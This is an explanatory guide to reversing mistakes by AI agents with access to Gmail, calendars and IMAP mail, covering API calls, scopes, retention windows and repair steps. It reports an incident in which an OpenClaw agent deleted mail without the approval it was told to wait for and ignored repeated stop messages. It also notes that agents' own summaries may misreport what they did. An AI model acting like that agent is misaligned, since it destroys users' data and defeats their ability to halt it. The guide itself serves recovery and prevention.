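# Undoing an AI agent's email, calendar and messaging actions

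## What can be undone, and the order of work after a mistake

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, often without a person approving each step. People give agents access to their email, calendar and chat accounts to sort mail, answer it or arrange meetings. The user can reverse some of these actions in a few clicks. Others require an administrator, who can reverse them only for a limited time, and some are permanent.

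A request to "delete these messages" can have four outcomes. The agent may archive the messages, which removes them from the inbox but keeps them in the mailbox, where a search still finds them. It may move them to the trash, where the user can restore them until the provider empties it. It may delete them permanently, so that the user can no longer find them, but the administrator of a company or school account can still restore a copy for a limited period. Or there may be no copy left that anyone can recover. The user's inbox looks the same in all four cases, and the agent may report each one as "deleted".

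Which of the four applies depends on the command the agent sent and how it sent it. Most agents use a provider's API, the interface that lets software act on an account at Google, Microsoft, Slack and others, rather than clicking through a mail program as a person would. Each action in an API is a call with a name and a list of the items it applies to. Gmail has one call for trashing a message and another for deleting it. Google's *Method*, the reference page for the deleting call, warns developers that deletion is immediate and permanent and advises them to trash messages instead.

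Before a program can make calls, the user must grant it one or more scopes, which are named permissions that determine which calls it can make. Google lets outside programs request access to Gmail, Calendar and Contacts, among other products. Gmail's delete call requires the scope for full mailbox access, so the call fails if an agent without that scope attempts it.

IMAP, the Internet Message Access Protocol, is an older access path that many mail programs use across providers. To delete a message over IMAP, a program marks it as deleted and then sends a second command, expunge, which removes the marked messages. An agent's other access paths include a command-line tool, a hosted connector (a ready-made link to the account that a company runs on the user's behalf), and the provider's website in a browser. The same request can affect the stored mail differently depending on the access path.

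Google's warning to developers that deletion is "permanent" describes what a program can no longer do after the call, but doesn't establish whether the provider still holds a copy. For organisations, Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* describes a further stage in which an administrator can restore messages that the user cannot, followed by a last stage in which neither the administrator nor Google can. A private account has no administrator, so this option isn't available.

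### Stored data and delivered information

An agent's actions change stored data, such as the messages in a mailbox, the entries in a calendar or the posts in a channel. Anyone who has a copy of the earlier data and permission to write it back can reverse those changes. Some actions also give information to another person, and nothing the user does in their own account can make that person forget it. Often one action has both effects. If an agent moves a meeting with eight guests, the user can move the calendar entry back in seconds, but the guests may have read the notice and one of them may have changed a train ticket.

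In their November 2026 preprint *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi state that an action allows full restoration if and only if three conditions hold.

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history that the user can open or in a copy made before the action.
2. The user can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

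Failing any one of them spoils the restoration. Suppose an agent archives three hundred messages from a crowded inbox. Every message still exists and nobody else has noticed anything, but without a record of which messages the agent moved, the user cannot tell them from the thousands archived in earlier years. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents that work on the same systems, points out that an action often destroys the information needed to reverse it, which is the general reason for making such a record beforehand. Saving the affected items first, so that someone can write them back, is called prior-state capture.

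The second condition fails when only an administrator can reach the deleted mail. The third fails as soon as an email arrives at an outside address, even if the sender's copy is intact and under their control. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to build a scale of five classes, R0 to R4. They wrote it for all kinds of tool calls, and their tests use files, databases and browser tabs, so the examples in the last column below are added illustrations, not ratings from the paper.

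| Class | What puts an action in it | Added example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing in the account or outside it | The agent lists tomorrow's appointments |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the user can write it back, and no outsider has observed the change | The agent trashes a message and the user moves it back to the inbox |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an equivalent state that the user accepts, at a limited cost that the user can know | The agent removes a private appointment for good, and the user enters it again from a saved copy |
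| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access rights and passwords also belong here | The agent permanently deletes a message that only an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys data beyond recovery, or has another effect that nobody can call back or make good | The agent posts a message in a chat channel that customers read |

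On this scale, the four results of "delete these messages" are R1 for archiving (given a record of what the agent moved), R1 for trashing, R3 where only an administrator can restore the messages, and R4 where they are gone. The same call can belong to different classes in different accounts because Waghmare and Sufi rate an action for a particular person with particular powers. For example, permanent deletion may be R3 in a company mailbox but R4 in a private one. An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one, and an unrated call counts as R4.

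The scale measures only recoverability. A "thanks, received" message to a supplier is R4 because it has reached an outsider, but it harms nobody. If an agent trashes a contract on the morning of the signing, the contract can be restored, but the user may still lose the deal if nobody looks in the trash in time. Waghmare and Sufi state explicitly that their classes do not replace a judgment of how serious an action is.

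The rating scheme is ambiguous for calendar changes that notify other people. A message that the agent means to deliver to an outsider is R4, but when a change to stored data only triggers a notification, the paper's convention is to rate the change and ignore the notification, so moving the meeting with eight guests could count as restorable. A literal reading of the third condition would give the move a higher rating. The paper's only reviewer, a coauthor, often departed from its draft ratings, partly because of assumptions about who might observe a change. The stricter reading seems better for a user repairing a calendar, because the guests did get the notice.

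### Restoration and compensation

Restoration puts the earlier state back. Compensation is a further action, such as a correction or an apology, that makes up for an effect that can't be reversed. Writers on AI agents disagree about whether to class a sent email as compensable or simply irreversible.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) divides actions into four classes: idempotent (used here for actions that change nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. It counts a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi put an email to an outsider in R4 because a later message does not undo the disclosure of its content.

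They disagree because they apply different tests. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their instructions while the agent is working, so they ask whether the situation after the correction is acceptable under the new instructions. If an agent has sent a proposal for an indoor dinner and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue, a second email may be good enough. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone can take back the delivery itself. They agree on the facts, since Zhai and colleagues also write that no planner, however good, can unsend an email that has arrived.

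Other work shows the same split. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification as compensation. *CoAgent* treats external mail as irreversible, and its system holds back such a call until the agents ahead of it in the agreed order have finalized their work. The stricter label is safer for a user deciding whether an agent may send mail unsupervised, because a correction works only if the recipient reads it and cannot make confidential material confidential again. Once an email has been sent, though, compensation is the only option left and is worth doing well.

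### Stopping the agent and closing its access

The order of work after a mistake depends on what gets worse with time. An agent that is still running may do more damage, and providers keep deleted items only for a limited period, which is already running out.

The first step is to stop the agent, and a message telling it to stop may not work. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, had told an agent built on OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. In February 2026 it started deleting without her approval. Yue messaged it four times between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on (Willison, 2026). According to PC Gamer, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

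An agent that seems to have stopped may still have processes running in the background. OpenClaw documents a separate kill command for these, but the user has to ask the agent to run it, so it is not much use if the agent is ignoring the user. For an agent that runs locally, disconnecting the computer from the network is cruder but more reliable, because neither the agent nor its background processes can then reach the account. For an agent hosted by a company, the user has to use that agent's own stop control or cut off its access from the account itself.

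Revoking access is a separate step from stopping the agent, because a stopped agent still has its credentials and may use them when it starts again. In a Google Account, the user opens the page of linked apps, selects the agent under "Access to your Google Account", opens its details and removes the access. Google states that the app can then no longer reach the account. The details also show what the app was allowed to do, and the user should record this before removing access because it narrows down what could have happened.

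Revoking a program's access does not always stop it immediately. A program usually proves its right to act with an access token, a string that the provider issues after the user consents. Under *Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, 2013), the internet standard for cancelling tokens, a revocation request invalidates the token and, where applicable, the other tokens based on the same consent. But Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, and a program can keep using one until it expires, even after an administrator has blocked the program from getting another. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation reduces this delay by cancelling tokens in near real time, but only for applications that support it.

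Agents that work through a browser rely on a session cookie, which keeps the browser signed in. Microsoft's sign-in service cannot directly revoke a session that another application has issued. Stopping the agent therefore comes before revoking its access, because revocation alone may not stop it for an hour or more. An administrator can also disable the whole account, but that locks out the person who has to help with the repair.

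### Keeping what is left

The next step is to leave the trash unemptied. The user can move messages out of the trash in a minute, but once it is emptied, only an administrator can restore them, and sometimes nobody can. Google's recovery tool for administrators, for example, does not restore deleted drafts, deleted labels or messages deleted from the spam folder. A second agent sent to clean up after the first could also make items harder or impossible to recover, so it is unwise to use one before anyone knows what the first one did.

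The user should next save the agent's log, before anyone restarts, updates or uninstalls the program. The agent's account in the chat is a poor substitute, since a model may summarise events, leave some out or get them wrong. OpenClaw's status command prints a read-only report that includes the end of the log and blacks out access tokens, so the user can safely share it. The end of the log may not go back as far as the first mistake, so the user should also copy the complete file.

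The user lists the agent's calls from the log, noting when each one ran, on which account, which items it touched and which people it reached. The agent's scopes show which calls it could have made. An agent without permission for full access to a Gmail mailbox cannot have used the permanent deletion call there, so missing messages are more likely to be in the trash or the archive. If the agent did have that permission, the user has to check the log for the call itself, because an empty inbox does not prove that messages were permanently deleted.

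### Restoring in the order of the deadlines

The next step is to sort the list by recovery deadline, because the number of messages affected is a poor guide to urgency. Suppose the agent archived three hundred messages, trashed forty, permanently deleted twelve and sent one email. If the provider's undo-send window, the short delay before a message leaves, is still open, the email comes first because it can be stopped only within seconds. The twelve permanently deleted messages come next, which only an administrator can try to restore, followed by the forty in the trash. The three hundred archived messages have no deadline and can wait, although the user will notice them first. Retention windows, the periods for which deleted items stay restorable, differ between providers in length and starting point. Google counts from the day of deletion, so the message's age doesn't matter.

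In an organisation, the user should now ask the administrator for a hold, which keeps items from being purged while people look for them. Google recommends placing the hold in Vault, its tool for retaining and searching an organisation's data, before starting a restoration. Restored items can take several days to appear in the mailbox, and nobody can pause the restoration once it is running. Vault may also contain messages that the ordinary recovery tool can no longer reach, but an administrator can only export these, not restore them directly to the user's mailbox.

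Restoration should reverse only the agent's changes. After a mistake, colleagues may accept invitations, the user may file new mail, and somebody may add an appointment. Restoring the whole calendar from the night before would remove that appointment along with the agent's changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole saved copy erased a colleague's later edits every time. It is safer to restore one item at a time, and to check with the people involved if someone has changed an item since.

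Notifying the people the agent contacted usually comes last, so that they get one message describing how things now stand instead of several. This correction should go to everyone who received something, including guests who got only an automatic notice of a calendar change, and it should state clearly which earlier message to disregard. If someone may act on the mistake in the meantime, because the agent sent a wrong account number or cancelled tomorrow's meeting, the correction should go out as soon as the agent has stopped, before any work on the mailbox.

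## Restoring mail deleted or archived in Gmail

Gmail stores each message once and uses labels such as INBOX and TRASH to determine where it appears. Archiving a message removes its INBOX label. Trashing it adds the TRASH label, and Gmail permanently deletes the message after 30 days. Until then, the user or a program can reverse either change by restoring the message's original labels. Permanent deletion removes the message itself, so relabeling can't restore it.

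Gmail defines system labels such as INBOX and TRASH, while users create their own labels, such as "Tax". Programs can apply INBOX, TRASH, SPAM and UNREAD to existing messages, but Gmail applies SENT and DRAFT automatically. Labels apply to individual messages, even though Gmail displays whole conversations. When a program trashes a conversation, every message in it goes to the trash, but a reply that arrives later does not get the TRASH label. The reply can then appear in the inbox without the messages it answers, which may be the user's first sign that an agent has been trashing mail.

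### The calls that archive, trash and delete

Six Gmail API calls archive, trash, delete or restore messages. The table lists the narrowest of Google's general mailbox scopes that permits each call. "Full access" means the mail.google.com scope.

| Call | Effect | Scope | Messages per call | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Moves a message to the trash | gmail.modify | 1 | untrash |
| untrash | Takes a message out of the trash | gmail.modify | 1 | trash |
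| modify | Adds and removes labels on a message | gmail.modify | 1 | modify, with the two label lists swapped |
| batchModify | Makes the same label changes to many messages | gmail.modify | 1,000 | batchModify, with the two label lists swapped |
| delete | Permanently deletes a message | Full access | 1 | None |
| batchDelete | Permanently deletes many messages | Full access | Probably 1,000 | None |

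The limit for batchDelete is less certain than the others. Google's reference for Python programmers, *Gmail API . users . messages*, lists a limit of 1,000 for batchModify but not for batchDelete. In *Gmail API batchDelete*, a guide from the email software company Nylas, Muhammad gives 1,000 for both and warns that a larger request fails as a whole.

Gmail's API has no separate call for archiving, so a program archives a message by calling modify or batchModify with INBOX in the list of labels to remove. It can also trash up to 1,000 messages at once by calling batchModify with TRASH in the list of labels to add. Muhammad recommends this as the recoverable way to clear mail in bulk. An agent log entry that reads only "batchModify" could therefore mean archiving, trashing or harmless relabelling, and the two label lists are needed to tell which.

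Swapping the lists of labels to add and remove does not always restore the earlier state. Suppose an agent removes INBOX from 1,000 messages, 400 of which the user had archived long ago. The call doesn't change those 400, but the swapped call adds INBOX to all 1,000, so the 400 archived messages return to the inbox. An exact repair needs a list of the messages the first call changed.

The agent's log may also show the wrong number of affected messages. A successful batchModify call returns an empty response, and Hazik, a product director at Nylas, describes the call as best-effort, meaning that Gmail may change some messages in a batch even if others fail. The mailbox may therefore have changed even when the log shows an error. The count for batchDelete can be too high because Google doesn't guarantee that the listed messages still existed when the program made the call.

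### What the narrower scope prevents

According to Google's list of Gmail scopes, gmail.modify lets a program read, compose and send mail, but not delete it immediately and permanently by bypassing the trash. Only the full-access scope allows a program to delete messages and conversations that way. Google tells developers to request full access only if their program needs to do this, since narrower scopes cover everything else.

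This restriction protects messages well, but not everything in the mailbox. PyPI's *gmcli*, the page for a command-line tool that requests only gmail.modify, says that even a bug in the tool cannot destroy mail irreversibly. That claim is slightly too broad, because the scope allows two kinds of permanent deletion.

Google states that its call for deleting a draft does so immediately and permanently and "does not simply trash it". The recovery tool for administrators doesn't restore deleted drafts either. The call works with gmail.modify and also with gmail.compose, a scope for managing drafts and sending mail, so an agent with only gmail.compose can permanently delete a draft the user wrote.

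The other is the deletion of labels. With gmail.modify, a program can permanently delete a label that the user created. Google then removes the label from every message that carried it, but doesn't delete the messages. Creating a new label with the same name takes seconds, but working out which messages belonged under it may take hours.

The scope also doesn't prevent delayed deletion. If an agent trashes a message and nobody restores it within 30 days, the user can no longer recover it, even though the agent never made a call to delete it. Gmail also permanently deletes spam after 30 days, and a program can apply the SPAM label like any other changeable label. An agent that wrongly marks a contract as spam may do more harm than one that trashes it, because the administrators' tool does not restore messages deleted from the spam folder.

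### Getting a trashed message back into the inbox

The untrash call may not return a message to the inbox. Google says only that it "removes the specified message from the trash". The clearest source on this point is OpenWork Labs, a company that builds on the API. Its *Restore a Gmail message from trash* tells developers to add the INBOX label with a separate modify call if they want the message in the inbox. Without that label, a message outside the trash is in effect archived, so a user who checks only the inbox after a repair may conclude that it failed.

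The response to untrash includes the message's labels, so a program can check each message for INBOX and add it where it is missing and the user wants it. One batchModify call can remove TRASH and add INBOX on up to 1,000 messages. The call should add INBOX only to messages that were in the inbox before the agent acted, since the agent may have trashed mail the user had already archived.

Repair scripts can also miss trashed mail altogether. The call that lists messages omits trash by default, as Nylas points out, and gives no warning. To include it, the script has to request messages labelled TRASH or set the option that includes spam and trash.

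Gmail's conversation-level untrash call restores every message in a conversation, including any that the user had trashed on purpose before the agent ran. Untrashing messages individually avoids this.

### Recovery in a personal account

The user of a personal account can restore a trashed message for 30 days without any programming. The steps in Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* are:

1. Open Gmail on a computer, click "More" on the left and then "Trash".
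2. Tick the box beside each message to recover.
3. Click "Move to" at the top and choose the inbox or another destination.

The same folder offers "Delete forever" and "Empty Trash now", so users may want to check the button before clicking. If a message is not in the trash, the user can open the search options and change "All Mail" to "Mail & Spam & Trash" to search everywhere Gmail might still hold it.

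Officially, nobody can recover a permanently deleted message, but users who sign in can still ask Google to try, through the "Request email recovery" section of *Gmail messages are missing*. On the signed-out page, Google doesn't state which messages qualify, how long after deletion a request can succeed, or how often requests succeed. A request takes little effort, so the user should make one on the day of the loss, but they should not give an agent access on the assumption that a request would work.

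### Recovery in a Workspace account

Google Workspace is Google's service for organisations, whose administrators manage accounts through a website called the Admin console. A trashed message stays in the user's trash for the same 30 days, and during that time the administrator's tool cannot restore it, because the tool does not cover data still in the trash. Once the message leaves the trash, the user can no longer restore it and the administrator has 25 days to do so. Google gives these steps:

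1. Sign in to the Admin console with an administrator account and open "Directory", then "Users".
2. Find the user, open "More options" and choose "Restore data".
3. Select a date range within the last 25 days.
4. Select Gmail as the type of data and click "Restore".

The date range refers to when Gmail permanently deleted the message, not when the agent trashed it. Suppose an agent trashed a message on 1 March, Gmail permanently deleted it on 31 March, and the administrator starts work on 10 April. The earliest date the administrator can select is 16 March, so 1 March is unavailable, but the range only has to include 31 March.

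The administrator selects a date range rather than individual messages, so this can also restore mail that the user deliberately deleted in that period. A narrow range limits this. Google tells administrators to look for the restored messages in the user's inbox, and some may need filing again.

Besides deleted drafts, deleted labels and messages deleted from the spam folder, the tool leaves out the arrangement of labels nested inside other labels.

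An organisation that uses Vault may still have older messages if a retention rule or hold covered them. Vault can export these messages but can't restore them to the mailbox. A program can do that with the Gmail API's insert or import call, either of which adds a message to one user's mailbox without sending it to anyone. These calls can also restore a message from any other complete copy, such as one the agent saved before deleting the original, and they work in personal accounts too.

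According to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, mail that a program imports this way is visible only in All Mail unless the program specifies labels for it. The insert call also dates a message by when Gmail receives it unless the program tells it to use the date in the message's header. Otherwise, a restored email from 2019 would appear at the top of the inbox with today's date.

#### Whether administrators can restore what an agent deleted

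Google's instructions for administrators cover data that was "permanently deleted within the past 25 days". They don't mention the API or exclude deletions made by a program, so read literally, they include a message that an agent removed with the delete call. However, Google describes the 25 days as following 30 days in the trash, and tells developers that the delete call "cannot be undone".

The API reference describes an option for the import call that favours the wider reading. The option marks a message in a Workspace account as permanently deleted, which Google explains as outside the trash and visible only to a Vault administrator. So an organisation can still have a message that the user has lost. The delete call probably leaves messages in a similar state, but this option concerns importing and Vault, so it doesn't show that the Admin console can restore them. An administrator should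 try to restore the messages immediately and assume that the 25 days began when the agent made the delete call.

### Two timelines

The following dates apply Google's periods to a message that an agent removed on 1 March.

| Event | User can restore it until | Workspace administrator can restore it until |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trashes the message and nobody empties the trash | 31 March | 25 April |
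| The agent trashes the message and someone empties the trash on 10 March | 10 March | 4 April |
| The agent permanently deletes the message | Not at all | 26 March, if the tool covers API deletions |

In an organisation's account, a trashed message can be restored for 55 days, and a permanently deleted one for at most 25. Emptying the trash early makes both the user's and the administrator's deadlines for restoring the message 21 days earlier. In a personal account, a message trashed on 1 March cannot be restored after 31 March, and one that the agent permanently deleted on 1 March may never be restorable.

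Waiting until the last day of the period to restore mail is risky because restored mail can take days to appear, so an administrator who chose the wrong dates may find out only after the period is over.

### How fast an agent can empty a mailbox

Each call a program makes to Gmail uses a set number of quota units, and Google currently limits a program to 6,000 units a minute for each user. A batchDelete call uses 50 units however many messages it contains. At 1,000 messages a call, deleting 10,000 messages takes ten calls and 500 units.

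The program also has to find the messages. In Muhammad's example script, each listing call returns up to 500 messages and uses 5 units, which adds 20 calls and 100 units. The total of 600 units is a tenth of the one-minute allowance, so the quota would not slow the agent down. The time needed depends on how quickly Gmail responds to the 30 calls. Summer Yue's unanswered messages to her agent spanned three minutes, long enough for the quota to allow this whole deletion many times.

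Handling the same 10,000 messages one at a time is much slower.

| Method | Units for 10,000 messages | Time needed under the quota |
|---|---|---|
| batchDelete or batchModify | 500 | Less than a minute |
| untrash or modify, one message at a time | 50,000 | About 8 minutes |
| delete, one message at a time | 100,000 | About 17 minutes |
| trash, one message at a time | 200,000 | About 33 minutes |

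Google recommends trashing messages over deleting them, but a single trash call uses twice as much quota as a single delete call. A developer whose agent keeps hitting the quota limit might switch to delete for speed, despite the greater risk. For bulk operations, deleting has no such advantage, because batchModify with the TRASH label uses the same amount of quota as batchDelete and leaves the messages recoverable.

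Google changed these quotas on 1 May 2026, including the number of quota units used to trash a message. According to Nylas, projects that used the API between November 2025 and April 2026 keep their earlier quotas for now, so an agent built on an older project may work at a different speed. Under either set of quotas, restoring messages is as quick as trashing or archiving them, provided that someone knows which messages to change and how.

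### Rebuilding the earlier labels

Gmail keeps a history of changes to each mailbox, which a program can read with the history.list call. The history shows which labels were added to or removed from each message, and which messages were permanently deleted. Reading it requires only permission to view mail, or the narrower permission to view labels and headers, so a program can find out what happened before anyone gives it permission to change anything.

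Gmail gives each change a number called a history ID, which is higher for later changes, and history.list returns everything after the ID that the program supplies. The program must supply an ID from before the agent's run. It can use the ID of a message that last changed shortly before the run, or one that a mail program saved when it last synchronised. The ID of a message that the agent changed does not work, because it now corresponds to the agent's change or a later one. Zero does not work either, as a developer found in *Gmail API history id = 0 is Invalid*, a thread on a Google developer forum.

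The program then reads the history page by page, with up to 500 records on each. A message's earlier labels follow from a simple rule:

earlier labels = current labels − labels added + labels removed

Suppose a message now has the labels "Tax" and "Processed", and the history shows that the agent removed INBOX and UNREAD and added "Processed". The program removes "Processed" and restores INBOX and UNREAD, leaving "Tax" in place. If the agent changed a message several times, the program reverses the changes from latest to earliest. It can group messages that need the same correction and send them to batchModify 1,000 at a time.

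Google's documentation is inconsistent about how much each record contains. A June 2015 release note says that history.list returns all of a message's current labels, so that programs can work out its state before and after a change. The current reference for history.list says that messages in the response typically have only their own ID and that of their conversation. The repair works either way, because the lists of added and removed labels are enough to reverse the changes. To check the current labels as well, a program may have to fetch each message separately, which would take about 33 minutes for 10,000 messages under the quota.

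Gmail's history records don't show when a change was made or which program made it. Changes by the user, the agent and other mail programs all appear in one sequence, so someone has to compare the history with the message IDs in the agent's log to tell them apart. If something other than the agent changed a message later, the repair should leave that message for the user to check, because the user may already have dealt with it.

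For permanently deleted messages, the history lists IDs but not contents. It still helps, because it distinguishes permanent deletion from trashing and provides a second record besides the agent's log. While the history lasts, Muhammad therefore overstates the problem when he writes that a script's own count is the only record of what batchDelete removed.

Google's *Synchronize clients with Gmail* states that history records are typically available for at least a week and often longer, but in rare cases for much less time. The period may be "only a few hours", according to the reference for history.list. If the starting point is too old, a history.list call returns a 404 error and the program can no longer read the changes from that point.

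This deadline comes well before the others. If an agent archived and trashed mail on 1 March, the user can restore the trashed messages until 31 March, but the record of their earlier labels may be gone after 8 March. So someone should save the history as soon as the agent stops, even if the relabelling can wait.

### Why mass archiving can be harder to sort out

Gmail keeps archived messages indefinitely, but bulk archiving can still be hard to undo. If an agent archives 10,000 messages, they join everything the user had archived before, and the user cannot tell from the missing INBOX label which ones the agent moved.

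If the agent had trashed the 10,000 messages instead, they would be in a folder that holds only the last 30 days of deletions. The user could pick out the handful of messages they had trashed themselves and move the rest back. Trashing is still the more dangerous mistake if nobody notices it within 30 days, but until then it can be easier to repair.

Archived messages can be restored at any time, but the history, which is the best evidence of which ones the agent archived, expires. After that, the next best source is the agent's log, if it contains message IDs. Without either, the user can only approximate, for example by searching for unread mail outside the inbox, since people usually read a message before archiving it. This search misses everything the user had opened but not yet dealt with, which may be the mail that matters most, and it fails completely if the agent also marked the messages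 as read.

### Filters the agent left behind

A Gmail filter is a rule that acts on incoming mail, for example by sending every message from a certain address to the trash. An agent asked to keep the inbox tidy may create one. Creating filters through the API requires a separate scope, gmail.settings.basic, so an agent with only gmail.modify cannot do it. An agent that works in the browser can create filters on the same settings page the user would use.

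A filter belongs to the account, so it keeps working even after the user stops the agent, removes the agent's access and restores the old mail. Each new message the filter trashes stays in the trash for 30 days. If an agent created such a filter on 1 March and the user discovers it on 20 April, messages that arrived before 21 March have already left the trash. In a personal account, the user can't recover them by ordinary means, but in a Workspace account the administrator has until 25 April to restore the earliest ones.

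To find these filters, the user opens Gmail on a computer, clicks "Settings", then "See all settings", and opens the "Filters and Blocked Addresses" tab. Google advises looking for filters that include "Delete it", which sends incoming mail to the trash, or "Skip Inbox", which archives it. Before removing a filter, the user should copy its conditions, such as the sender's address, so that a search for them across mail, spam and trash can find the messages it has already trashed or archived.

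The user should also check the "Forwarding and POP/IMAP" tab. POP and IMAP let other mail programs collect messages, and the POP settings can archive or delete Gmail's copy of a message after another program has collected it. A forwarding rule can send new mail to an address the user does not recognise.

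## Deletion over IMAP

The same IMAP commands work at almost every mail provider, but an identical deletion may leave the message in the mailbox indefinitely at one provider and leave no copy at another. *RFC 9051*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for the current version of IMAP, defines the commands. What happens to the message also depends on the provider's settings and backups, and on the mail program the agent uses.

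### Marking and expunging

To delete a message over IMAP, a program first adds the \Deleted flag to it with the STORE command. The message stays in its folder until the program sends the EXPUNGE command, and until then the program can remove the flag with STORE. EXPUNGE permanently removes every flagged message in the folder, and IMAP has no command that reverses this.

EXPUNGE also removes messages that the agent never marked. Suppose the user's own mail program has marked thirty messages but not yet expunged them. If an agent marks one more and sends EXPUNGE, the server removes thirty-one. A safer form, UID EXPUNGE, takes a list of unique identifiers (UIDs) and removes only the marked messages on that list.

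Leaving a folder can also delete messages, depending on the command a program uses. CLOSE permanently removes all messages flagged \Deleted without reporting which ones. UNSELECT, LOGOUT and switching to another folder remove nothing. If an agent has marked messages but not expunged them, disconnecting it from the network is safer than letting it shut down normally, because it might send CLOSE as it shuts down. The user, or someone helping, can then search for messages with the \Deleted flag and remove the flag. Other mail programs should be offline during this repair because they can expunge the same folder.

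Anyone using an agent's log to work out what it deleted has to allow for shifting message numbers in the server's replies. Besides its UID, each message has a sequence number, which is its position in the folder and drops by one whenever an earlier message is removed. In an example from the IETF standard, the server removes messages 3, 4, 7 and 11 but reports them as 3, 3, 5 and 8.

The shift can also make an agent delete the wrong mail. If it tries to delete messages 3 and 4 by position and expunges after each one, it removes the original messages 3 and 5. Using UIDs avoids this.

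### Trash is a folder

IMAP has no trash command. To keep deleted mail recoverable, a program has to move it to a trash folder, and the server may not identify one. *IMAP LIST Extension for Special-Use Mailboxes* (Leiba and Nicolson, 2011) defines a \Trash label that a server can attach to a folder so that programs can find it whatever its name. On some servers, the labelled folder may only display messages that have the \Deleted flag, so expunging those messages would remove them from the trash folder too.

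The MOVE command transfers a message to another folder as a single action. A move of many messages can fail partway, but the server must leave each message in at least one of the two folders, so none is lost. If the destination folder doesn't exist, the server must return an error and not create the folder.

A moved message gets a new UID, so the number in the agent's original request no longer identifies it. The server normally reports the old and new UIDs in a reply named COPYUID, which may show, for example, that messages 42 to 69 are now 1202 to 1229 in the new folder. With that reply and the name of the original folder, a program can move back exactly those messages. If the log lacks the reply, the next best option is to search for the Message-ID header, which Pimalaya's *Himalaya*, the guide to a mail program covered below, describes as stable across folders.

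### How Gmail handles IMAP deletion

Gmail uses labels instead of folders, so it has to translate IMAP deletions. Google's developer reference page *ImapSettings* describes two settings that control how it does so.

If the first setting, autoExpunge, is on, Gmail expunges a message as soon as a program marks it as deleted. Otherwise, Gmail waits for the program to send an EXPUNGE command.

The second, expungeBehavior, determines what happens once the message has gone from the last folder visible over IMAP. It has three main values:

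- **archive** keeps the message in All Mail.
- **trash** moves it to Gmail's trash.
- **deleteForever** deletes it immediately and permanently.

Under the "last visible folder" condition, if a message has both the INBOX and "Tax" labels and both appear as folders, deleting it from the inbox leaves it under "Tax" whatever the second setting is. But users can hide a label from IMAP, as Nicolson (2008) explained in *New in Labs* when Gmail introduced these options. If the message's only other label is hidden, the inbox is its last visible folder, so the second setting applies.

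When a mail program deletes a message over IMAP, Gmail by default expunges it automatically and archives it. In *When moving messages out of imap mailbox, the "Delete" action is not*, a bug report for the mail program Thunderbird, a user named chaz complained that supposedly deleted messages were "lingering" in All Mail. If an agent has deleted too much, those messages can therefore be restored in the same way as mail archived through the API.

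Another user in the same thread tested all three values. Gmail's settings page let the user choose something other than archiving only when automatic expunging was off. With either "trash" or "deleteForever" selected, the message stayed under its original label in Gmail, although Thunderbird no longer showed it. Thunderbird had probably marked the message as deleted and hidden it without sending an expunge. A message that has disappeared from one program may still be in the inbox, so users should first check Gmail in a browser.

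### The same deletion on three accounts

Suppose an agent deletes one message from the inbox with these commands:

1. SELECT INBOX
2. UID STORE 42 +FLAGS (\Deleted)
3. UID EXPUNGE 42
4. LOGOUT

The table assumes that the message is in no other visible folder, that automatic expunging is off on the second account, and that the ordinary server follows the standard.

| Stage | Gmail, default settings | Gmail, set to deleteForever | Ordinary IMAP server |
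|---|---|---|---|
| After the flag is added | The message has left the inbox but remains in All Mail | The message is still in the inbox, marked as deleted | The message is still in the inbox, marked as deleted |
| If the agent stops here | The user can return it to the inbox from All Mail | Removing the flag cancels the deletion | Removing the flag cancels the deletion |
| After the expunge | No further change | Gmail has permanently deleted it | The server has permanently removed it |
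| What remains for recovery | The message itself, with no deadline | At most, recovery through Google | A backup, if the provider keeps one |

The agent's log could look almost the same in all three cases, so the user has to check the IMAP section of Gmail's "Forwarding and POP/IMAP" tab to know which column applies. They should do this before giving an agent access, because changing the settings later won't restore mail that is already gone.

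Google's reference lists the two settings as separate fields and doesn't rule out combining automatic expunging with deleteForever. If a program managed to set both, marking a message as deleted would permanently delete it.

### Deleting from Gmail's Trash or Spam

Deleting a message over IMAP from Gmail's trash or spam folder is likely to be permanent even under the default settings, although Google's settings reference doesn't cover this case. Archiving the message makes little sense there, since it would take the message out of the folder and keep it. An agent should not expunge either folder unless the user has agreed to lose everything it deletes there.

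Moving a message to the trash folder instead puts it where the user expects to find it, with Gmail's usual 30 days for restoring it. The manual for mu4e, another mail program, tells Gmail users to have messages moved this way and not to use the trash flag.

### Himalaya, a mail program for agents

AI agents can run Himalaya, a command-line mail program from the open-source project Pimalaya. Nous Research's Hermes agent comes with *Himalaya*, a set of instructions that includes how to delete a message, using "message delete" and the message's number. Pimalaya also lists a Himalaya skill, a similar set of instructions, for OpenClaw.

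In the later releases of version 1, a configuration setting determines what this command does. According to a changelog on Rust Digger, a site that tracks software written in Rust, the flag-based style adds the \Deleted flag, and otherwise Himalaya moves the message to the trash. Moving is the better choice for an agent because, with the flag-based style, any program that later expunges the folder completes the deletion, while a Gmail account with default settings archives the message.

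According to Rust Digger's *Changelog* (2023), when a message being deleted is already in the trash, Himalaya's underlying library adds something to it, presumably the \Deleted flag, instead of moving it again. An agent told to delete the same message twice may have marked it for permanent removal.

Two other commands in version 1 act on whole folders. The expunge command deletes all messages marked for deletion, so it carries the same risk as IMAP's EXPUNGE. The purge command empties a folder, and it is safest to assume that it bypasses the trash. According to Pimalaya's release notes, version 1.1.0 added a "--yes" option to purge, which probably lets an agent run the command without stopping for confirmation.

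#### What changes in version 2

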